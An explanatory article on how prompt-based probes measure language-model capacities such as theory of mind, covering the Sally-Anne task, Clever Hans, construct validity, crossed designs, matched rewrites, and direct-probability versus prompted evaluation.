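# Prompt-based probes of language-model capabilities and whether they isolate the target capacity

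## What is a prompt-based probe, and when does it isolate a capacity?

A prompt-based probe is a set of prompts, with a rule for scoring the answers, designed to measure one capacity of a language model. The capacity might be reasoning about what other people believe, drawing analogies, or knowing which questions the model is likely to get wrong. Drawing a conclusion about the capacity from the score is hard, because the score can rise or fall for unrelated reasons. Psychologists have had the same problem with tests of children and animals for more than a century, and most of the useful vocabulary for describing it comes from them.

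In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models, and broke each one down into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. The claim is whatever its authors conclude about mathematical reasoning. A probe has the same four parts, but its phenomenon is usually narrower.

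A prompt-based probe uses only a model's inputs and outputs. It differs from a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output.

### What goes in and what comes out

A language model takes in text and outputs probabilities. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which can be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with a number. The model turns these numbers into vectors, passes them through its layers, and produces one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided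 by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1.

To produce text from the model's next-token distribution, software draws one token from it (or takes the most likely one), adds that token to the end of the prompt and runs the model again. The probability of an answer several tokens long is therefore the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second given the first, and so on.

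How a researcher reads this output affects the result. Suppose a prompt ends with the words "Sally will look for the ball in the", and the model gives "basket" a probability of 0.60 and "box" 0.25, with the rest spread over other words. Reading the probabilities shows that "basket" is 2.4 times as likely as "box". Sampling a single answer produces "box" one time in four. Always taking the most likely token produces "basket" every time, so the researcher can't distinguish this model from one that gives "basket" 0.99.

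Developers train many recent models to write a reasoning trace, text that works through the problem before the final answer, because it improves performance on tasks involving logic. The answer depends on the trace, so the probability of "basket" at the end of one trace holds only for that trace. Another run may produce a different trace and end at "box". To estimate how often such a model gives a particular answer, researchers usually have to run the same prompt many times and count.

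### The Sally-Anne task

Sally and her ball come from the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983 to find out at what age children understand that other people can be mistaken. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, adapted it for a study of autistic children, and their version, with two dolls, is the one most people know. In a common telling it goes like this:

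1. Sally puts a ball in a basket.
2. Sally leaves the room.
3. While she is away, Anne moves the ball from the basket to a box.
4. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where she will look for the ball.

The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move and still believes the ball is where she left it. The experimenter also asks where the ball really is and where it was at the beginning, to check that the child followed the story.

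The task tests theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others and predict what they will do. According to Keller and Eisenmann, this ability develops in children between the ages of four and six. The task works only if Sally's belief is false, so that a child who considers her belief gives a different answer from one who considers only where the ball is. If Sally had watched Anne move the ball, a child could answer correctly by pointing to the ball without thinking about Sally.

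The task needs little adaptation for a language model. The story becomes a paragraph, and the last step becomes a question or an unfinished sentence.

### Passing without the capacity

A model that answers "basket" might have worked out what Sally believes, or it might always name the first container the text mentions. The second strategy would get a perfect score if, in every story in the set, the object starts in that container and the character leaves before the move. The position of the right answer would then be a confound, meaning something other than the capacity that varies with it in the prompts and could produce the same answers.

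A famous confound in psychology involved a horse called Clever Hans. Wilhelm von Osten, a schoolteacher, exhibited him in Berlin in the early 1900s, and Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof. Von Osten was sincere, and Hans could perform for other questioners too. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described how he tested the horse. He and von Osten each whispered a number in Hans's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the two men repeated each sum after learning the answer, he got 29 of 31.

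So the horse needed a questioner who knew the answer. Pfungst next put large blinders on him. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort does not explain the drop. Pfungst eventually found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, a questioner involuntarily leaned forward very slightly, and Hans started tapping. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, also involuntarily, and Hans stopped.

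A check for a confound is useful only if it actually removes the confound. An earlier attempt at the same check on Hans nearly went wrong because von Osten's blinders were too small. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had looked around them, and he answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted these as trials in which Hans could not see, which made Hans seem to do well without seeing anyone.

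Unlike Hans, a language model may have already seen the test. Its training data includes much of the public internet, where the Sally-Anne story appears many times with its answer. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in the training data. With contamination, a model may answer correctly from memory, without reasoning about Sally. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, concludes that whether a test is good depends partly on who takes it. A story that works well with four-year-olds, who have never heard it, may tell us very little about a model that has seen it many times. Reusing test data makes contamination worse, and Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed took data from existing benchmarks.

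### Failing with the capacity

A test can also miss a capacity that is present. This error gets less attention, perhaps because it has no example as famous as Clever Hans. A child who understands false beliefs might still give the wrong answer, "box", because the story was long, the question was confusing, or two places and two dolls were too much to keep in mind.

*1985 paper on the theory of mind*, an article in The Transmitter about the autism study, describes one remedy that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. In her version, Sally photographs the ball in the basket before Anne moves it, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. The photograph goes out of date just as Sally's belief did in the original task, but the question is not about anyone's belief. If a child fails both tasks, the difficulty may lie in the storytelling, and failing the original task is then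 weak evidence about theory of mind.

Models can also fail a test for reasons other than lacking the capacity it targets. Keller and Eisenmann describe experiments in which models failed altered false-belief stories where the container was transparent, so the character could see inside. Many of the errors went away when the prompt explained what a transparent container lets a person see. In those cases, the models had trouble with a fact about transparent containers, which is different from being unable to represent a belief. A difficulty in the test that is not part of the capacity is called a task demand. Counting or keeping to a fixed answer format can also be a task demand.

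In practice, reducing one error tends to increase the other. Researchers can reduce false passes by making the stories stranger and adding twists, but each twist gives a model another way to fail for reasons unrelated to belief. Making the stories plain and familiar reduces false failures, but it also makes them easier to answer from memory or by a shortcut.

### Construct validity

Psychologists treat the general problem as one of construct validity, which is how far evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the named capacity. The classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), defines a construct as an attribute, such as anxiety or intelligence, that testers postulate in people and take test performance to reflect. Nobody can observe a construct directly or determine how much of it a person has from any single measurement outside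 the test.

Cronbach and Meehl's main example is an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation alone doesn't show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would also sweat at failing an exam. The tester therefore looks for results that the two interpretations predict differently. X also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt people's thinking, but hardly at all with their vocational aims. This pattern fits anxiety and not ambition. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations around a construct a nomological network. In their view, the network gives the construct its meaning, and an interpretation of a test is justified when the scores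 behave as the network predicts.

They wanted the result stated as a matter of degree and showed how to put rough bounds on it. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a test meant to measure creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance the two tests have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, then 36% is a tentative lower bound on the share that creativity explains. The true figure seems to lie between 36% and 84%, which is a wide range but much more informative than calling the test valid.

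The paper's most important sentence for probes is near the end: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane built on this by making the interpretation and use of scores central to validity theory. Testing specialists now usually hold that validity belongs to an interpretation of scores rather than to the test itself. For example, the same Sally-Anne score might be decent evidence that a model can follow a short story but poor evidence that it can reason about minds, so each interpretation needs its own support.

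Language-model research has been slow to provide evidence that benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. Most of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and it is hard to show that a score measures a capacity when people disagree about what that capacity is.

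### Two meanings of "capacity"

Part of the disagreement is over what "capacity" means. Saying that a model can reason about beliefs may mean that it answers questions about them correctly across a wide range of stories, wordings and settings. Or it may mean that the model has an internal process that records what Sally believes separately from where the ball is, and uses the record of her belief to predict what she will do. Cronbach and Meehl allowed for both, since their constructs range from near-"pure description" of how behaviours go together to hypotheses about unseen entities and processes.

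A hypothetical result shows the difference between the two claims. Suppose researchers write 200 new stories. In half of them the character is out of the room when the object moves, and in the other half the character watches it move. A model gets 190 right. Always naming the first container would score only 100, as would always naming the object's actual location, so neither shortcut explains the result. Recall of particular items is also an unlikely explanation, because the stories are new. The result is therefore good evidence for the first claim, at least for stories of this type.

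Success on the 200 stories leaves open whether the model reasons about beliefs. The rule "name the place where the object was when the character was last in the room" also gives the right answer to all 200, without using the character's beliefs. Researchers could add stories in which someone telephones Sally to tell her about the move. This rule would fail on them, but a longer rule with a clause about telephones would not. Each new kind of story the model gets right widens the range of its success and reduces the number of inner processes that could explain it, but more than one process always remains. Some people will reply that following a rule with enough such clauses is reasoning about beliefs. They may be right, but that is a dispute about what "reasoning about beliefs" means, and more stories will not settle it.

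Theorists of validity divide along similar lines. Denny Borsboom holds that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. For a language model, this is a claim about its internal workings. Freiesleben considers this too strict, because researchers who study those workings have mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition, and he prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network of relations. His preference seems right for the first meaning of capacity, but Borsboom's requirement is hard to avoid for the second, because anyone who claims that a particular process produced the answers is making a causal claim and needs evidence about causes.

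Hans did not have the capacity in either sense. His arithmetic looked general, covering sums, dates and musical chords, but he failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst could therefore reject the broad claim before he knew how the horse was answering. He found through separate work that Hans was responding to the questioner's head movements, which explained both the successes and the failures.

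## How is a family of prompts built to rule out other explanations?

Pfungst explained Clever Hans by changing one thing at a time, first whether the questioner knew the answer and then whether the horse could see the questioner. Researchers can do the same with a language model by writing a prompt family, a set of prompts made from one plan that differ only in chosen features. They name the capacity, list the rival strategies that would give the same answers and, for each one, add a condition on which it fails. They then balance wording and order, write new items, and check with people that the items are clear.

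### Naming the capacity and its rivals

Researchers need to define the target capacity narrowly enough to predict which changes to a prompt should change the answer. "Theory of mind" is too broad. "Predicting where a person will look for an object from what that person has seen" is better, because it implies that the answer should change when the prompt changes whether the person sees the object being moved, and should otherwise stay the same.

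Listing rival explanations takes imagination. Ivanova (2023), in *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, names word association as the most prominent shortcut for language models. A model asked whether a racecar or a school bus "was going so fast" can answer from the association between "racecar" and "fast" alone. Ivanova also warns that people and models may have different shortcuts available, so a list borrowed from child psychology will probably be incomplete. For the Sally-Anne story, the list would include naming the first container mentioned, naming the container that holds the ball now, and answering based on whether Sally left the room.

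### From two stories to four

In the usual pair of stories, Sally either leaves and misses the object being moved, or stays and sees it moved. A model that always names the same place will get one of them wrong. But a model could get both right by naming the old place whenever Sally leaves and the new place whenever she stays, ignoring what she saw. Two more stories can show whether a model is using this rule.

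| Story | Does Sally see the move? | Right answer | Answer from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally leaves | No | Old place | Old place |
| Sally stays and watches | Yes | New place | New place |
| Sally leaves but watches through a window | Yes | New place | Old place |
| Sally stays but is asleep | No | Old place | New place |

The rule scores 100% on the usual pair but 50% across all four stories. Always naming the old place or always naming the new place also scores 50%, and guessing averages 50%.

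Scoring the four stories as a set separates these strategies from the capacity more clearly. If passing a set requires getting all four stories right, a model that follows the rule or always gives the same answer never passes. A model that guesses passes 1 set in 16, or about 3 sets in 50. But set scoring heavily penalizes occasional mistakes. A model that gets each story right 90% of the time, with independent errors, passes only 66% of the sets, so it makes sense to report both the set score and the per-story score.

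The four stories form a crossed (or factorial) design, which includes every combination of two or more features. In the usual pair of stories, being in the room and seeing the move always go together, so a researcher can't tell which one the model is using. Crossing them lets the researcher estimate the effect of each. The natural measure is the log odds, here the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for the new place to its probability for the old place. It is positive when the model favours the new place.

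Suppose the log odds are −3 when Sally leaves, 3 when she stays and watches, 1 when she watches through the window and −1 when she stays but is asleep. Seeing the move adds 4 to the log odds, both inside the room (from −1 to 3) and outside it (from −3 to 1). But being in the room also adds 2, when it should add nothing. The model gets all four answers right while still relying partly on whether Sally left, and it might fail if the story gave weaker clues about what she saw.

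A crossed design separates only the features it crosses. In these four stories, the word "window" always goes with seeing and "asleep" always goes with not seeing, so a rule based on those words, and otherwise on whether Sally left, would give the right answer every time. The author could add stories in which the window's blind is down or Sally wakes up just before Anne moves the ball, but each further two-valued feature doubles the number of stories in a full design.

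### Minimal pairs and matched rewrites

A minimal pair is two prompts that differ only in a small detail that changes the right answer. The best-known examples are Winograd schemas, which Hector Levesque and colleagues turned into a test in 2012. In one, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it's too small" or because "it's too large", and the model has to work out what "it" refers to. A model that ignores the changed word gives the same answer both times and gets exactly one right. A preference for the first noun or for the word "trophy" therefore can't explain two right answers.

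Changing one word between prompts doesn't rule out strategies that use that word. Models had passed 90% on the Winograd test by 2020, but Ivanova notes that simple association could solve over 10% of the original items. Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave models only fragments of the sentences, such as "because it's too large." This fragment doesn't show whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase, yet the models still scored above chance.

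Minimal pairs can also make a model look sensitive to a detail when it may only be reacting to a change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed its answer on 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate.

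Yang and colleagues compare each edit with a matched rewrite, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and changes about the same share of tokens. The share has to match because paraphrases that alter more tokens can also change more answers. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they altered 60%. Yang and colleagues then used matched rewrites as the baseline to repeat an earlier study of medical triage, which had reported effects of gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, none of them for gender.

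A matched rewrite rules out general sensitivity to rewording as the cause of an effect. It can't show that there is no effect, particularly in a sample as small as the triage study's 100 patient descriptions. Yang and colleagues also concede that their paraphrases may have changed the meaning of some descriptions, which would make real effects harder to detect. They did detect an effect in a set of biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models they tested, though this rarely changed the answer.

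A null result could also occur because the model did not register the change. Yang and colleagues checked this by asking "Is this patient male?" after the swap. The smaller model's answer flipped in 87% of cases and the larger one's in 96%, so the models had registered the patient's gender.

A comprehension check tests whether the model has picked up the facts that the main question depends on. For the Sally story, the checks might be "Where is the ball now?" and "Did Sally see Anne move it?" If a model gives the wrong answer about where Sally will look and also reports that the ball never moved, it probably misread the story. If it gives the wrong answer but passes both checks, misreading is an unlikely explanation. Passing the checks shows little about how a model reached its right answers. Tracking what Sally saw is also part of the target capacity, so a model that fails the second check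 may have misread the story or may lack that part of the capacity. This check belongs in a separate run because it hints at the answer to the main question.

### Balancing the order and writing new items

Even with four good stories, the basket may always be the old place, or the old place may always come first in the text. Counterbalancing means varying such features so that each value appears equally often with each right answer. An author could make each container the old place in half the stories, mention each one first in half, and list each one first among the answer options in half. That gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 prompts for one scenario. *CogBias* (2026), a test of cognitive biases in language models, uses similar variations as separate conditions. It presents the same content in normal and reversed order, and compares a fixed order of answer options with a shuffled one.

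Counterbalancing doesn't remove a model's bias towards, for example, the first option, but it makes that bias favour right and wrong answers equally often. A strong enough bias can still hide a real capacity by bringing the score close to chance.

The items also have to be new. Changing a word or two isn't enough because, as Ivanova points out, a model may still connect "prize" in an altered item with "trophy" in the famous one. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) used synthetic names in its logic questions so that models would have to work from the stated facts. Such names protect against recall of facts about real people, but a Sally-Anne story that uses them still has the Sally-Anne plot, so a false-belief probe also needs new situations.

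Writing many new situations by hand is slow, but faster methods can produce flawed items. The original Winograd set had fewer than 300 items, all written by scholars. Its successor, WinoGrande, has thousands written by online workers, but some contain typos or unwarranted assumptions, such as that a person who is good at maths is likely to be a professor. Models can also write items, but these may resemble their training data and so be easier for them to answer.

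### Checking the finished items

A simple program can find some of the rival explanations that the author missed. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, trained logistic regression classifiers to predict the right answers to 19 benchmarks from surface features, mostly counts of single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Such a classifier can't reason about morality or causes, so when it does well, the items contain a shortcut. The classifiers did much better than chance on some benchmarks and no better than chance on others. A classifier of this kind would pick up "window" and "asleep" as shortcuts in the four Sally stories.

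Finding a shortcut doesn't prove that language models use it. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared models' scores on the items the classifiers got right with their scores on the rest. Some models did better on the items with the shortcut, but the pattern was uneven, and they call the evidence inconclusive.

The other check is to test the items on people, because an author who has written dozens of stories knows what each one is supposed to mean and may not notice when one is unclear. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 items from each of nine published benchmarks and had 117 people each answer a portion of them. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a task about whether remarks are supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected by chance. The official answer for "There's nothing wrong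 with the quotations or discussing her art" was "unsupportive", but people rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average.

Many of these tasks concern humour or morals, where people reasonably disagree, so not every disagreement points to an error in the benchmark. A question about where Sally will look should produce much more agreement. If a quarter of readers aren't sure whether she could see the box from the window, the author should rewrite the story before giving it to a model.

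### Fact probes and the causal view

Many of these precautions were responses to problems with an early kind of probe, the fill-in-the-blank test of factual knowledge. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues built one called LAMA in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They wrote a template for each relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]", filled in the subject and had the model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the blank. The model scored a point if it ranked the right word first.

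Petroni and colleagues included a baseline that always gave the most common answer for the relation. On their largest set of facts, it scored 22.0%, against 32.3% for BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter model that predicts missing words. For one-to-one relations such as "capital of", which have no common answer, the baseline scored 1.8% and BERT-large scored 74.5%. BERT was clearly doing more than guessing common answers, but Petroni and colleagues cautioned that it might have learned which names occur together without "understanding" the sentences. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) added conditions to test this possibility. One inserted a negation into each sentence, which should change the answer but might make little difference to a model that works by association.

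LAMA used only one template for each relation. Petroni and colleagues knew that another wording might produce higher or lower scores, and argued that their scores were therefore a lower bound on what a model knows. A lower bound is a poor basis for ranking models, since the template may suit one model and not another. In *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022) treated this as a problem of causal inference. They wanted to measure the model's effect on the score, and identified three biases that could distort that measurement.

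One other explanation is prompt preference, where a model does better with wordings that resemble its training text. Cao and colleagues wrote at least five equivalent prompts for each of 32 relations and tested four models. For the relation between people and the languages they speak, BERT-large scored 3.90% with one prompt and 65.44% with another. The ranking of the four models changed with the prompt on 31 of the 32 relations.

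Instance verbalisation bias comes from the choice of name for a person or place. BERT completed "The capital of the U.S. is" with "Washington", but completed "The capital of America is" with "Chicago". For all four models, fewer than 40% of predictions on average stayed the same across different names for the same thing.

The remaining one, sample disparity, comes from differences in the models' training data. BERT's included Wikipedia, the source of most of LAMA's facts, and GPT-2's did not. Cao and colleagues trained both models further on the Wikipedia passages that accompany LAMA. The gap between BERT-large and GPT-2-medium shrank from 16.5 points to 9.4, so the difference in training data accounted for much of BERT's apparent advantage.

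Their correction, called back-door adjustment, averages over the features that distort the comparison:

P(E | do(M = m), R = r) = Σₚ Σₓ P(p, x) · P(E | m, r, p, x)

Here E is the score, m the model, r the relation, p the prompt and x the named instance. The "do" means that the researchers set the model and change nothing else. In practice, they sampled several prompts and names, weighted them equally and averaged the results. To test the averaging, they ranked eight models on 1,000 random selections of 20 relations. The most common ranking appeared in 5.5% of runs when one prompt and name were drawn at random each time, and in 68.5% with averaging.

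That is a large gain in stability, but a stable ranking can still be wrong. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the prompts equally is an assumption, and the average also depends on which prompts are included. Averaging also does little about sample disparity in practice, because every wording tests the same facts and a model trained on more of them keeps its advantage.

The scores are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small and had no training in following instructions. Researchers have also moved from fill-in-the-blank prompts to questions. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) notes that fill-in-the-blank prompts can underestimate models that generate text from left to right.

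The causal approach has lasted better. *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) argues that back-door adjustment is unusable when the confounder can't be observed, and instead uses front-door adjustment, which estimates the effect through an intermediate step. *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (2026) uses the model's written reasoning as that step. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the prompt as a treatment and the score as its outcome to choose the best prompt for each query. All three papers aim to improve the model's answers. Yang and colleagues apply causal thinking to measurement again. Their matched rewrites address whether an effect is larger than the effect of rewording, a question that Cao's averaging leaves open.

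### Rivals nobody listed

A prompt family rules out only the explanations its author thought of, and even careful authors miss some. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example from infant psychology in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*, an essay based on a December 2025 lecture. In a 2007 study, infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and then nearly always reached for the helper. The experimenters used control conditions to test other explanations, such as whether infants simply preferred upward motion, and their preference for the helper disappeared.

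In 2012, a group led by Damian Scarf noticed that the climber bounced only in the helping scenes, when it reached the top. They varied the bounce independently of the helping, and infants reached for whichever puppet had appeared in the scene with the bounce. When both scenes had a bounce, the infants split evenly. Kiley Hamlin, who led the original study, replied in 2015 that small differences in the new scenes might have kept infants from seeing that the climber had a goal. A replication across 37 laboratories in 2024 found no significant preference for the helper.

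The problem in Hamlin's reply also applies to prompts, because a change meant to be neutral may alter the task. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, wrote three prompts for predicting the star rating of a review, matched for structure, word choice and length. One presented the rating as coming before the review, one as following from it, and one asked for another person's guess at the rating. Accuracy was similar, but a GPT-3 model was noticeably more certain with the first prompt. The three prompts did not all produce the same rating on 1,954 of 10,000 restaurant and business reviews. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, found that instructions emphasising agreement, contradiction or uncertainty changed how models judged the same pairs of sentences.

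The question at the end of the Sally story can cause the same problem. "Where will Sally look for the ball?" and "Where should Sally look for the ball?" differ by one word, but a sensible reader could answer "the basket" to one and "the box" to the other. That change in meaning is easy to spot, but "Where will Sally look first?" is harder to judge, because "first" may only make the question clearer or may imply that her first attempt will fail. Asking people can show whether they take two wordings to mean the same thing, but a model may still treat the wordings differently.

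## Can the way a model must answer hide what it can do?

A model's answer depends on the required format as well as the wording of the question. Three researchers could give the same model the same Sally story and disagree about whether it passed if one had it finish a sentence, another had it choose a lettered option, and a third let it write a paragraph.

### Reading the same output in different ways

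A researcher with access to a model's probabilities can compare those it gives to two whole sentences, such as "Sally will look in the basket" and "Sally will look in the box". They can also leave the sentence unfinished and compare the probabilities of a few listed endings, without showing the model the list. Without access to probabilities, they can show the model labelled options and ask for a letter, or let it answer freely. A free answer then needs scoring, either by a rule such as "contains the word *basket*" or by a second model.

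Suppose a prompt ends with "Sally will look for the ball in the", and the model gives "kitchen" a probability of 0.30, "box" 0.22, "basket" 0.20 and "wicker" 0.12. The remaining probability goes to words that name neither container, and the model always continues "wicker" with "basket".

| Reading | What the researcher sees | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely word | "kitchen" | Fail |
| "basket" against "box" | 0.20 against 0.22 | Fail |
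| All wordings of each option, added up | 0.32 against 0.22 | Pass |
| One sampled answer | The basket 32% of the time | Usually fail |

The second row is an example of surface-form competition, in which different wordings of one answer split its probability. Katz (2026) warns in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* that this can make a simple comparison misleading.

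Options of different lengths cause another problem. For example, one option might be a single token with probability 0.10 and the other three tokens with probability 0.40 each. The first is more likely overall (0.10 against 0.064), but the second has the higher average per token, so which one counts as the model's answer depends on the formula the researcher chooses.

These numbers don't determine which letter the model would choose. Listing the options creates a new prompt with its own probabilities, and the model also has to connect each container with its label.

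### Measuring language and asking about it

In 2023, many researchers were testing models' knowledge of grammar by asking them whether sentences were grammatical. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared this method with reading the models' probabilities directly. They tested three versions of Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series.

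In the first of four experiments, the models predicted the last word of simple factual sentences and of news items. In the second, they chose between two endings for a sentence, such as "arrow" or "interview" for "The archer released the". The other two experiments used pairs of sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". In one, the models were asked about each sentence separately, and in the other, they were shown both and asked which was better.

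Each experiment had a direct version and three versions that asked a question or gave an instruction. In the first experiment, the version most similar to the direct one put the question "What word is most likely to come next in the following sentence?" before the unfinished sentence, so the model still had to continue that sentence. The version least similar to the direct one quoted the unfinished sentence, asked for the best next word and ended with "Answer:".

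Direct probabilities nearly always gave the best results. Hu and Levy also found that direct and prompted scores generally correlated less across items the further the prompt was from the direct version and the further the task was from predicting a word. Models that did better than chance answered the questions more accurately when shown both sentences of a grammatical pair.

Failing a question about a grammatical rule is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks knowledge of the rule. A model that reliably gives "has studied" a higher probability than "have studied" after a third-person singular subject has picked up the rule in some form, whatever it answers when asked.

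Linguists call this underlying knowledge "competence" and its use on a particular occasion "performance", a distinction Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Hu and Levy suggested that a model's competence might lie in the probabilities it assigns to sentences, and its performance in its answers to prompts. Roni Katzir had argued that models have no such gap because, unlike people, they can't use more time to correct a slip. That was reasonable for the models of 2023, but models that write a reasoning trace can benefit from more time.

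### Smaller models lose more

In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while putting the sum in a story adds a task demand. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tests whether such demands hurt weaker models more, as they do younger children. The study used two versions of each of four tasks on 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none trained to follow instructions.

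| Task | High-demand version | Low-demand version | Did the gap shrink as models grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit patterns (analogy) | Write the missing digits | Compare probabilities of listed answers | Yes (*p* = 0.009) |
| Trick word problems | Write the answer | Compare the right answer with the tempting one | Not significantly |
| Last word of a passage | Ask which word comes next | Read the word's probability | Yes (*p* = 0.005) |
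| Grammatical pairs | Ask which sentence is better | Compare sentence probabilities | Yes (*p* = 0.046) |

The pattern was not universal. In the Pythia family, for example, the gap on three of the tasks hardly changed with size.

Hu and Frank also ran the digit-pattern and last-word tasks on one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training. On both tasks, the model began to perform well earlier with the low-demand version. When an ability seems to emerge therefore depends partly on the test.

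The trick problems show that an easier format can also overstate what a model can do. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. The smaller models gave the right answer slightly more probability than the tempting one, but they gave other answers much more probability than either. A test that compares only the two answers counts this as success, though it is weak evidence that the models could avoid the tempting answer by working through the problem.

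### Results from newer models

Both studies used models that are now old, and the advantage of direct probabilities has not held up for larger ones. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared the two methods on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. On grammatical pairs, models below 70 billion parameters did better with direct probabilities, and those at or above 70 billion did better with questions. The two methods still often gave different answers on the same items. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25.

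Direct probabilities are also a less natural measure of some capacities. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models infer "The movie is not excellent" from "The movie is good". Comparing the probabilities of "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" as the next sentence usually gave lower accuracy than asking the models about the inference. This is unsurprising, because listeners may draw the inference even though speakers would rarely say it. The high scores on the questions may also be misleading. When Cho showed both sentences, the inference was always option 1, so a model that always answered "1" would get a perfect score. The models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

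In a larger study, direct readings of confidence still had a clear advantage. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models text versions of 13 psychological tasks. In one, the models answered two-choice questions and rated their confidence. The researchers then calculated how often right answers were rated higher than wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. In the 41 models that allowed a good comparison, the stated ratings scored 0.57 and the probabilities of the answers scored 0.76. People's stated ratings scored 0.71. Asking the models only for ratings would have missed most of the information in their probabilities about which answers were right. Larger models' ratings were generally better, which fits Hu and Frank's pattern.

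Commercial models also do better when answer options are listed. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compares six models on 150 questions from one day in April 2026, with and without five options. Removing the options lowered accuracy by about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, 13% for Grok 4, 15% for GPT-5 and 22% for GPT-4o-mini. The paper suggests that GPT-4o-mini relied more on eliminating wrong options. If so, part of its score with options came from information in the list.

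### What the options give away

A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question from the options alone. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right answer without seeing the question. It scored 83% on a version of TruthfulQA with two options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would score 10%. The options therefore contain clues, but a model that sees the question may not use them.

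Some ways of using the options take skill. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 56% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The reasoning traces sometimes showed crude shortcuts. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "car engine" over "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle" because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", the model no longer found the right answer.

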